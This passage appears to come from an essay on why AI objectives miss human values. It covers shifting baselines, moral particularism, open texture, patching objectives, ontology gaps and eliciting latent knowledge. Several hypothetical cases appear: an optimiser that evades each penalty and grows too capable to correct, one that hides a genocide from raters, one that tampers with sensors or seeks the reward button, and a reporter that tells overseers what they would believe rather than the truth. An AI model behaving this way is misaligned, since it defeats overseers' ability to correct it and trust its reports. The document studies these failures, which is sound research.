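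Albrecht and his colleagues then interviewed more than 50 people in the region between April and December 2003. He reports that they mostly conveyed their distress in very general terms or by gesture. Dora, whose property lay next to a mine, clenched her fist to show how her stomach felt when she woke at night. Yet the same people were exact about particular losses. Dora's manager could not sleep for the noise of trucks across the creek, and another resident came close to tears over a rare woodland banksia that a planned mine threatened. They lacked a term for whatever these losses had in common.

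It is less certain that the people interviewed had one thing in common. Albrecht had the word before the interviews began. The interviews were partly meant to see whether it applied, and he chose the published extracts to illustrate it. Several extracts concern asthma, cancer, money or companies that would not listen, all of which people can resent without missing a landscape. He also extends the word to war, gentrification and distress at seeing distant forests cleared on television. A term this broad may combine several values that an overseer would need to keep apart.

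The word has at least made research possible. Albrecht's team devised an instrument to measure solastalgia, and a later paper, *Solastalgia* (2007), has been cited more than 1,100 times. The word did much less for the valley. When Albrecht published it in 2005, he expected the mining there to intensify and spread.

### Losses that nobody names

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how a loss can escape notice. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it finds at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. When the next generation takes over, the stocks are smaller, and that lower level becomes the new standard. Pauly called this the *shifting baseline syndrome*.

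Pauly's slides for a 2016 talk, *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, illustrate it with photographs of anglers' trophies at Key West, Florida, taken in 1956, in the 1980s and in 2007. Beside the 1980s picture, Pauly remarks that the anglers are "still happy and proud". The photographs come from work by the ecologist Loren McClenachan, who used such pictures to estimate the size of the fish. In *Conservation Biology* in 2009, McClenachan reported that the average trophy fish had shrunk from about 19.9 kilograms to 2.3, and that the price of a fishing trip had not fallen to match. An overseer who judged the fishery by what customers were willing to pay would have missed the decline.

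A steady fall of that size over 51 years is about 4 per cent a year, too little to notice from one summer to the next amid the ordinary luck of fishing. The same arithmetic applies to revision. Suppose well-being on the recommender falls by 4 per cent with each revision, and the overseer notices only changes greater than 20 per cent. An overseer who compares each state with the previous one never notices the decline, while one who remembers the original state notices it at the sixth revision. But if a new overseer takes over after every five revisions and treats the state they find as normal, each sees a fall of only about 18 per cent. After fifty revisions, well-being has fallen by 87 per cent without any overseer noticing.

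People are therefore more likely to name what they have lost when the loss is large within the period over which they compare past and present. The mines transformed the Upper Hunter within a couple of decades, and many residents had known the valley before the change.

Someone also has to remember the earlier state, or have a record of it. Howard, one of Albrecht's interviewees, knew that his ancestors had left the north of England to escape soot and smoke, and he remarked that the industrial revolution had caught up with the family after a hundred and fifty years. A record helps only if it is accurate. Pauly's slides show that over-reporting from China long concealed a decline in the world's fish catch since the late 1980s.

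Finally, the people affected need to compare experiences. Someone alone with such a feeling tends to blame herself, as Harps did.

Memory seems the least strict of these conditions. Wood had worked in the laboratory for five years before the promotion, so she could compare her situation before and after it. Korbel had never had a job without harassment, so she had not lost anything, but other women's accounts gave her the contrast that her own past could not. This analysis rests on only three cases, and the choice of cases is biased because nobody can cite a value that vanished without anyone noticing. Even the fish are only a partial example of unnoticed loss, since Pauly and McClenachan did notice it with the help of old photographs.

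### Whether the earlier proxy was wrong

Suppose community well-being collapses, and the recommender's designers then find a word for it and add it to the proxy. Whether they are correcting a mistake in the first version depends on what happened when they found the word.

People who name a value may have discovered one that was there all along. Fricker describes Wood's case this way, as a blank where the name of an experience should have been. If so, true utility always included the attribute, and the proxy was wrong from the start, even if nobody could have known it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume this. The discovery reading fits sexual harassment well, because Wood's arm hurt, and women left their jobs and sued their employers, before anyone had the phrase.

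Or the word may have helped to create the value. Falbo argues that concepts help people interpret their experience, and that they also assign people to roles and shape what others expect of them. A label such as "sexual harassment" lets people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already recognise, but it also distorts their understanding of that experience, as Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs*.

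At the speak-out, people had not yet settled what the phrase covered. Susan Madar used it to describe being passed over by employers who wanted someone prettier. Angela Faust, Wood's daughter, used it to describe how a former boyfriend treated her after refusing her a share in the business she had helped him build. Both women had real grievances, but the phrase affected which grievances people grouped together and demanded an end to.

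On this construction reading, the earlier proxy was not wrong to leave out the grouped attribute, because that attribute did not yet exist. The proxy could still have been wrong about the fear, the pain and the lost wages, which already existed. Whoever supplies the word also gains some control over what the overseer will want from then on, as does whoever writes a master list of objectives.

People's values may also have changed. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that people cannot properly evaluate in advance. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, such as what a durian tastes like. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. Having a first child may do both, so prospective parents cannot work out how good it would be for them or rely on their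 present preferences to judge it.

Losing a home landscape might reveal a value or create one. If residents learn from the loss how much the landscape already meant to them, the loss is epistemically transformative and the discovery reading is right. If the loss makes someone care about landscapes after being indifferent to them, the value is new, and a proxy that omitted it was correct for that person until then.

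Tsjalling Swierstra and other philosophers of technology describe similar changes across whole societies. In what they call *technomoral change*, a new technology alters the moral standards that people use to judge it. A common example is the contraceptive pill, which loosened the connection between sex and reproduction and so changed what many people thought about sex outside marriage. Someone who assessed the pill only by the standards of the year before its release would have missed this change.

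In *Design for Value Change*, Ibo van de Poel distinguishes several kinds of value change. A new value can emerge, or an existing one can change in its relevance to a technology, its importance, how people understand it, or what it requires in practice. These changes call for different revisions to the proxy. A new value, or an old one that has become relevant, needs a new term. A change in importance needs only a new weight. A change in understanding keeps the term but alters its meaning, as happened to the people who revised their criteria while grading a language model's outputs. In each case, the proxy may have been right when the overseer wrote it, but keeping it unchanged would be a mistake.

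Whether the Key West anglers of 2007 had lost anything depends on whether their values had changed. If they still valued large fish, they had lost something without knowing it. If their values had changed, they were content with small fish and had no complaint. The price of the trips fits either account. One way to find out would be to show the anglers the photographs from 1956. If they then wanted the large fish back, they had presumably valued them all along and only lacked knowledge of the past, although a striking photograph might also create the wish.

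This matters for revision because a system that slowly erodes an attribute may also erode the overseer's concern for it. An overseer who accepted every change in their own values as legitimate could end up approving of whatever the system had done. But if they rejected every change, they would be stuck with their original values, and would have had to dismiss what the women in Ithaca learned from one another.

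### When the loss cannot be reversed

Naming a value after it is lost is most useful when the loss can be undone. Albrecht observes that drought depresses farming communities, but joy and confidence return with the rain. His interviewees expected no such recovery from mining. They thought little of the companies' attempts to restore the land, and one said the people of Singleton would be left with "The Final Void" when the coal was gone.

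We can quantify the difference with the recommender example. Suppose well-being can fall but never rise, and the designers name it partway through the decline. From then on, they give the system the correct objective. The best result they can still reach depends on how much well-being was left when they named it.

| Well-being when the designers can name it | Highest utility still possible |
|---|---|
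| 5 or more | 20 |
| 3 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 17.3 |

If the designers recognize that well-being was missing from the proxy only after it has reached zero, adding it doesn't change what the system does. The best state the site can still reach is the one it reached under the incomplete proxy.

Revision can still protect the same value elsewhere. The 1981 guidelines could not give Wood back the years after her promotion, but they covered women who had not yet had a boss like hers. A planner in another valley can consider solastalgia before approving a mine. Discovering one missing value may also make an overseer suspect that others are missing, although how much stronger that suspicion should become is a separate problem.

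Naming a value after one community has lost it can help protect it elsewhere only if other communities still have it. If one system runs every site and changes them all at once, no unchanged community remains to protect. There is also none to compare with the changed ones, a comparison that might have helped people name the value sooner. This is a reason to wait before making an irreversible change, or to make it in one place first.

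A late revision to the objective also needs a weight for the lost attribute, and the people best placed to judge that weight are those who knew the earlier state. In 2003 Albrecht could still interview people who remembered the Upper Hunter before the big mines. McClenachan could use photographs to estimate the size of the fish caught at Key West in 1956, but not what the anglers would have given up to avoid losing fish of that size.

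## Whether human values can be written as a list at all

In the cases described so far, people forgot attributes or found words for them too late, but there was eventually something definite to add. The revision model also rests on the assumption that the attributes form a definite list, numbered from 1 to L. Some philosophers deny that human values form such a list. If they are right, an overseer who forgot nothing and had a word for everything still could not finish the proxy.

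### What a kind person knows

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts from the example of a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts on it. McDowell argues that this ability is a form of knowledge, although the person may be unable to put it into words. They may not even have the concept of kindness, and may think of what they do as "the thing to do". An overseer could therefore act on a value without having a name for it.

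Kindness is also hard to separate from other abilities. Suppose an action would upset one person, but someone else has a right to it. Anyone who responded only to feelings would get this case wrong, so a kind person must also be sensitive to rights and able to tell which matters more. McDowell concludes that kindness, fairness and the rest are not independent abilities. We use their names to mark similarities among the results of a single ability, which is to see what a situation requires. On his view, a list with separate entries for kindness and fairness would treat one ability as several.

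Fixed weights also fit this picture badly. McDowell thinks that when courage requires someone to stay, the reasons for staying "silence" the danger rather than outweigh it, so in that situation the danger is no reason at all to leave.

McDowell's main claim is that nobody could capture an adult moral outlook in a set of rules. However subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even to someone who wrote them and had not changed their mind since. Philosophers call this *uncodifiability*. McDowell gives little direct proof of it, and spends more effort arguing against the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following some formula, stated or not.

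McDowell borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who is learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and sees no mistake. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the intended rule and the pupil's own. McDowell argues that our confidence in ordinary pupils comes from the interests, feelings and sense of similarity that people share, and cannot come from having detected a formula in their heads. Moral teaching works in the same way. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some talk about them, and goes on to judge new cases. If the pupil were following a hidden formula, someone would have to explain how they guessed it from so little.

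This removes one reason for thinking that a formula must exist, but it does not show that there is none. Wittgenstein's example applies even to adding 2, which has a formula. The case against a list therefore depends on the exceptions people keep finding.

### Duties with exceptions

In 1930, W. D. Ross agreed that no simple rule settles what to do in every case, but still listed seven duties: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid causing harm. Each duty always counts in favour of an act, though another may outweigh it. Ross left the weighing to judgement and did not claim that the list was complete.

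If Ross is right, the overseer's list could be short and nearly permanent. The hard part would be weighting the items on it, because the overseer cannot set the weights case by case for a system that acts on its own between revisions.

Jonathan Dancy rejects even the short list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* presents it, his version of *particularism* holds that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. It rests on the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another and make no difference in a third. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, it is considerate to wipe the sweat from a man's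 brow, but this is no reason to do it if he is a torturer at work.

A defender of principles can write each exception into the rule. A promise is then a reason to act unless the act is immoral, unless someone extracted the promise by force, and so on, with "no obvious stopping point". Dancy objects that the result only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it, and is no longer a reason itself. The promise counts in favour of the act, while the absence of force only allows the promise to count. An overseer can ignore this distinction, because a proxy only has to give the right score. The practical difficulty is that there may be too many exceptions for anyone to state in time.

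Holism does not settle how many moral principles there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the reply that the force of reasons might vary with context in a regular way. If goodness were non-malicious pleasure, for example, pleasure would count in some contexts and not in others, yet one short principle would cover them all. On Richard Holton's intermediate position, each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, a list of values could be revised correctly every time and still never be complete.

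### Pleasure in cruelty

Suppose a video site wants its viewers to enjoy themselves, but some of its clips are cruel. For each viewing, let P be 1 if the viewer enjoys the clip and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the clip is cruel and 0 if not. The overseer values the four combinations as follows.

| | Viewer does not enjoy it | Viewer enjoys it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless clip | 0 | 2 |
| Cruel clip | −5 | −7 |

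Pleasure adds 2 when the clip is harmless and subtracts 2 when it is cruel, so no fixed weight on pleasure is right for both. If the overseer fitted weights for pleasure and cruelty to an even mix of the four cases, the best-fitting weight on pleasure would be zero, and the overseer might conclude that pleasure does not matter.

Keeping the positive weight on pleasure and adding a penalty for cruelty gives 2P − 5C, which is correct in three of the four cases but scores the enjoyment of a cruel clip at −3 instead of −7. A larger penalty would not fix this. Suppose the site has to carry a cruel clip, perhaps because it is news, and the system decides only who sees it. C is 1 whoever watches, so the penalty is the same for every choice, and the system picks the viewers who will enjoy the cruelty, the ones the overseer would least like it to pick.

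What repairs the proxy is an *interaction term*, the product of the two attributes:

V = 2P − 5C − 4PC

The product PC is 1 only when somebody enjoys a cruel clip. The weight on pleasure is now effectively 2 − 4C, which is 2 for a harmless clip and −2 for a cruel one. The overseer could get the same result by splitting pleasure into two attributes, innocent pleasure and pleasure in cruelty, but either way somebody has to think of the combination.

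The site also has to record pleasure and cruelty together for each viewing. Suppose a viewer watches a harmless clip and a cruel clip. If she enjoys only the harmless one, the total value is 2 − 5 = −3, and if she enjoys only the cruel one, it is 0 − 7 = −7. Total pleasure is 1 and total cruelty is 1 in both cases, so any formula that uses only those totals gives both cases the same value, even if it includes interaction terms.

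Larger combinations can also matter. Enjoying a film villain's cruelty may be harmless, so the list would need another term for pleasure, cruelty and fiction together. With n yes-or-no attributes, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more.

| Attributes | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,793 |

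Thirty is roughly the length of the master lists that Bond, Carlson and Keeney showed to students. The last column is an upper limit, since most of the terms may be zero. A proxy with all the terms available could match any assignment of values to the possible cases.

A verdict can also reverse when attributes don't interact. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), describe someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that it was necessary to save a life and judges it right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again. Fixed weights can produce these reversals, with a small penalty for the broken promise and a large, equal weight on each life saved or lost. An overseer who sees verdicts reverse may therefore need to add another attribute rather than a product of attributes.

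The philosophers' examples do not show how many products a good proxy would need. A single example, such as the torturer, is enough to refute a universal principle, but an overseer could accept a proxy that gets such cases wrong if they were rare and the system did not seek them out.

### Cases the definition did not settle

Even with the right formula, somebody has to decide which clips are cruel. In the 1940s the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that terms for things in the world have *open texture*. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that however tightly people define such a term, there are possible cases, perhaps remote ones, in which there is no right answer to whether it applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it loosely, and a stricter rule could fix that, but no rule can settle every case that nobody has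 imagined. For example, "mother" seemed precise until it became possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to give birth.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can set a concept's boundaries. If examples and common practice set them too, people may still be able to judge whether an act is cruel when the definition of cruelty doesn't cover it. An AI system that has only the definition would have no basis for judging such a case.

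The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which Schauer (2008) calls "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world". A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are less clear. Brian Bix describes Hart's approach as a mixture of paradigms and criteria. Under this approach, a judge starts from the plain case and asks whether the new one is similar enough in the respects that matter for the rule.

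Hart thought such gaps arise partly because the lawmakers' own aims are indefinite. When they banned vehicles, they had cars in mind and had not considered whether quiet in the park mattered more than children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. Once a child arrives with one, they have to choose, and the choice makes their aim more definite. For an overseer in this position, the preference that the next revision will record does not exist until the case comes up, so it could not have been listed earlier.

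Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, replied that even plain cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is hardly what the lawmakers wanted to keep out. This kind of case is worse for an overseer than the toy car, because applying the definition would give a system no sign that the case is in doubt.

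Hart still thought people needed general rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he argues that law could not exist if officials had to direct each individual separately. An overseer who cannot approve every action of a system also has to rely on general terms, even though they leave gaps.

Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central human capabilities includes life, bodily health, play and ties to other people, and she treats it as open to amendment. She words the entries abstractly so that each society can work out what they require, and she denies that a large amount of one can make up for a serious lack of another. A list like this can guide a constitution because courts and legislatures interpret it, but if an overseer used it as a proxy for human values, the AI system would interpret it instead.

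### A pattern without a list

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that moral judgement must have more order than particularists allow. People learn a word such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and mostly agree. If the cruel cases had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, nobody could learn to do this. They conclude that the cases must share a pattern, even if no one can state it.

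The opposing view is that moral terms are *shapeless*, meaning that the cases each term covers have nothing in common at the level of plain description. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds no compelling argument against this view and some reason to believe it. Language models give the pattern reply some support, since they can often recognise cruelty in a new description without being given a definition. But they learned from human writing, so their success does not show that a learner without access to human reactions would find the same pattern.

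Human values may follow a pattern that would be useless written as a list. Both sides of the debate generally accept that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. A complete table of situations and their moral status would therefore be correct, but neither side would call something so long and full of irrelevant detail a set of principles.

A learner can judge well without extracting principles. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005), defends *transduction*, which means inferring directly from old cases to a new one without forming a general rule. He cites results in statistical learning theory showing that this can work better than generalising first, though he thinks whether people do it is a difficult empirical question.

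Suppose the video site stores a thousand clips that the overseer has rated, and gives each new clip the average rating of the five it most resembles. Even if this predicts the overseer's ratings well, it has no weight on pleasure and no term for cruelty, so the overseer cannot correct it by adding an attribute. They can instead rate more clips or change how the site measures resemblance. The second option brings back part of the original problem, because two clips may look and sound alike and differ only in whether the animal in them is in pain.

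The pattern reply therefore helps an overseer who can judge examples much more than one who has to supply the terms. The same person may be able to judge examples but not supply the terms, just as fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, even if there is one.

### Patching an objective

Exceptions become more serious when a system searches for them. The original statement of this problem in alignment writing is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site whose main contributor was the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It describes programmers who give an AI system the goal of human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then plans to use cocaine,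 and next to invent a drug that is on nobody's list. The programmers penalise each new plan, and the system goes on to consider paying humans to administer heroin, and later running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Eventually the system is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

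In round i, the system has an objective Uᵢ, and the programmers dislike the best option it can find, Xᵢ. They add a penalty Pᵢ that rules out Xᵢ, and the new objective Uᵢ₊₁ seems to work. When the system becomes able to consider more options, it chooses Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but falls just outside the penalty. This is expected because whatever made Xᵢ score well is likely to be true of its close neighbours too.

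The argument holds only when a system searches for whatever best meets its criterion, the domain has too many alternatives for anyone to check them all, and the programmers cannot specify exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses they could check every square, and in chess they could define a win. But most real domains are more like chemistry, where the single word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary.

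Errors in a set of rules matter more when a system searches through many options. Suppose the rules misjudge one option in 10,000. A person who makes ten decisions a day, considering one option each time, would encounter a misjudged option about once every three years. A system that compares a million options would encounter about a hundred, and would choose one of them if the error gave it the highest score.

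The comments on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give an early real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game whose rules required some ships to stay behind as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers slowed such swaps from 1982, but by Lenat's account their changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged so it would not slow the fleet.

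The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the best objection in a comment on the Arbital page. He agrees that maximising an explicit goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he doubts that anyone sensible will build such a system. If people cannot define what they want, they will have to build something that does not maximise an explicit definition. The patching argument would then count against one design, not AI systems in general.

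Christiano is right about its scope, but adding terms to an objective is the design in question. Developers who keep adding criteria to a rubric use a version of this design. Their systems differ from the one in the story because the language model that acts as judge can interpret a criterion more sensibly than a literal rule would allow. Each added criterion therefore covers more, though still not everything.

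The LessWrong post turns the pattern reply into a method by proposing that an AI treat patches as examples. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and is given a new prohibition each time. The robot could instead infer from what the prohibitions have in common that it should not break vases at all.

A commenter points out that the method works only when the intended rule is simpler than the unintended ones, as it is with vases. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, and a system that learned this would try to get the button pressed. The happiness story has a similar ambiguity. Penalties for heroin, cocaine and newly invented drugs fit both the rule "no drugs" and the rule "no happiness that bypasses what people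 care about". Only the second would stop the system from altering people's brains, and the system can learn it only if its model of the world contains something that corresponds to what people care about.

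## When the system's model of the world has no counterpart for the value

The recommender's designers may have a word for community well-being but find nothing in the system's model of the world that corresponds to it. This is an *ontology gap*, a case where something the overseer values has no known counterpart in the system's ontology. The definition includes "known" because a large trained network may contain a counterpart that nobody can find.

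### Diamonds before and after the nucleus

The standard example uses a much simpler goal than well-being. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, programmers want an AI system to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the story, they know about atoms but not what is inside them. The system's model is a list of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

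This works until the system encounters evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. Suppose it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, built of those atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the system's camera. The system would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior in ours would be hard to predict.

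A system that can adopt the new physics will predict better, but its utility function will refer to objects that its model no longer contains. A chemist would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and keep working as before. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and gives no formula for it.

Even with the chemist's answer, the old definition doesn't settle whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Once people think of a person as a set of brain regions and mental abilities rather than a single whole, they have to decide about a creature that has only some of them. Rebinding can therefore require a new decision about values, much as the first electric toy car did for Hart's lawmakers. The system could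 ask its programmers to decide, unless its definition of a programmer also depends on carbon atoms and so needs rebinding too.

A system could also lose track of diamonds without discovering new physics, simply by finding a more efficient way to store what it knows about them. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen long before any AI system revises physics.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

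*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave the problem its usual name. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model of the world in which its goal may no longer be well defined. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings mean the same under any model. De Blanc rejects this because the overseer cares about the world rather than the readings, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with the sensors.

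His procedure starts from an old model, a new model, and a utility function defined on the old model's states. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by that action's table, Tˣ. The new state then produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a table A. Both models use the same actions and readings.

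The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find φ, the procedure also needs a map ψ in the other direction. The two maps are good if either model can stand in for the other. Someone should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are the same, and looks for the maps that minimise

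Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

He tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found and the resulting utilities for his goal and for a second goal added here. Under the second goal, the old square 2 is worth 1 and the old square 3 is worth −1.

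| New square | Old squares it maps to | Utility, goal at right end | Utility, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own goal carries over as hoped. The second goal does not, because the new middle square has no counterpart and the procedure splits it almost evenly between a good square and a bad one. This gives it a utility of about zero, which reflects nobody's view of that square. De Blanc remarks that mapping to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is roughly true starting from the old model, where every square has at least a 0.85 probability of returning to itself, but for the new middle square the probability is only 0.276.

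Even in the successful case, the old goal can be read in two ways, because the right end of the old corridor was also the fourth square from the left. De Blanc admits that, at a stretch, the agent might reasonably stop one step short of the new end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. His procedure selects the end largely because the agent can see it. The search also started from random values and settled on several different solutions, and he reports the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

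A further weakness, more serious for human values, is that the procedure chooses maps using only predictions, without using the utility function they are supposed to carry over. Suppose the old model distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect fake and makes the same predictions about both whatever the agent does, but the utility function assigns value only to the real one. If φ and ψ swap the two diamonds, every term in the sum stays the same, so the procedure has no basis for choosing maps that match them correctly.

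### Values that depend on hidden variables

*The Pointers Problem*, a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that many human values depend on *latent variables*, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly. People see light and hear sound, and from these they infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Their values are mostly about the things they infer. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a smiling face, and may also care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about.

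To serve such a person, an AI system would have to find out what these variables refer to. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, because from the inside a latent variable feels like a pointer to something real. Sometimes it is one, as with the idea of a tree, which picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Looking at one tree helps anyone predict the next. But a person may also care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, even a more accurate model of the world will not contain anything that this variable refers to.

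Wentworth describes what happens if a system works from people's estimates instead. An AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures show it only if it has reached the news. The person ranks those worlds low but doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The system learns that people mind seeing mass graves, and favors worlds where the killing stays hidden.

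Asking the person to rank the system's actions would not solve this, since nobody can foresee all the effects of a complicated plan. Some actions may not fit into the person's model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. Watching what people do can also miss what they value, because if nothing I do affects a stranger, my behaviour gives no evidence of how much I care about that stranger.

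If the system adopts the person's model of the world, it also adopts that model's mistakes and predicts badly, but if it keeps its own, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined. For the recommender, one such variable is the designers' idea of a community. The nearest substitute that is well defined in the system's model is friendly comments, but people can write those out of fear of being shouted at.

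### Reporting what a system knows

In many cases the system probably does represent what people want to know, and the difficulty is extracting that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A trained *predictor* takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they would like.

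A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the theft in some form, because the theft explains what the camera shows.

ARC proposes training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables for the diamond's location into human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

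| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and people can tell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and people can tell | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and people cannot tell | No | Yes | No |

People can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand, so the training data contains nothing like the third row. Let d be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if a person would believe it is there and 0 if not. Suppose a reporter answers ad + (1 − a)b, for some weight a. In the training data d and b are always equal, so every value of a gives the right answer, and no number of further examples from the first two rows can determine a. In the third row, d is 0 and b is 1, so the answer is 1 − a, which is correct if a is 1 and wrong if a is 0.

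Mistakes in the data make the problem worse, because the simulator can learn to repeat them. If people mislabel 1 per cent of the cases in a predictable way, a perfect simulator matches every label, while a perfect translator matches only 99 per cent of them.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to break the tie. One is to have a person tamper with the camera and then label the case, knowing what happened even if other viewers are fooled. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. That second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it did.

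Another way is to penalise complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the two models. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of people does not. Suppose the model of people takes a million units of description and the dictionary takes ten for each of the predictor's variables. The translator is then simpler only if the predictor has fewer than 100,000 variables. Penalising computing time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

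These objections show only that a method could fail, because ARC rejects any method for which it can describe a coherent case of failure, however unlikely. The human simulator is therefore a reason to doubt any guarantee that a method works, but it is not evidence that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

ARC hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which the research group EleutherAI wrote a few years after ARC's report, still finds no surefire way to recover what a model knows and its overseers do not. It says the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks. Asking can be reasonable, but a plausible answer does not show which kind of reporter produced it.

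### Natural latents

A direct translator can exist only if the human's variables are some function of the system's. The main positive result is a theorem about when such a function exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define two conditions on a latent variable Λ that someone uses to explain how two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, are connected.

- *Mediation*: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
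- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any fair-sized portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about the molecules in a distant one.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection with a latent that satisfies mediation. According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

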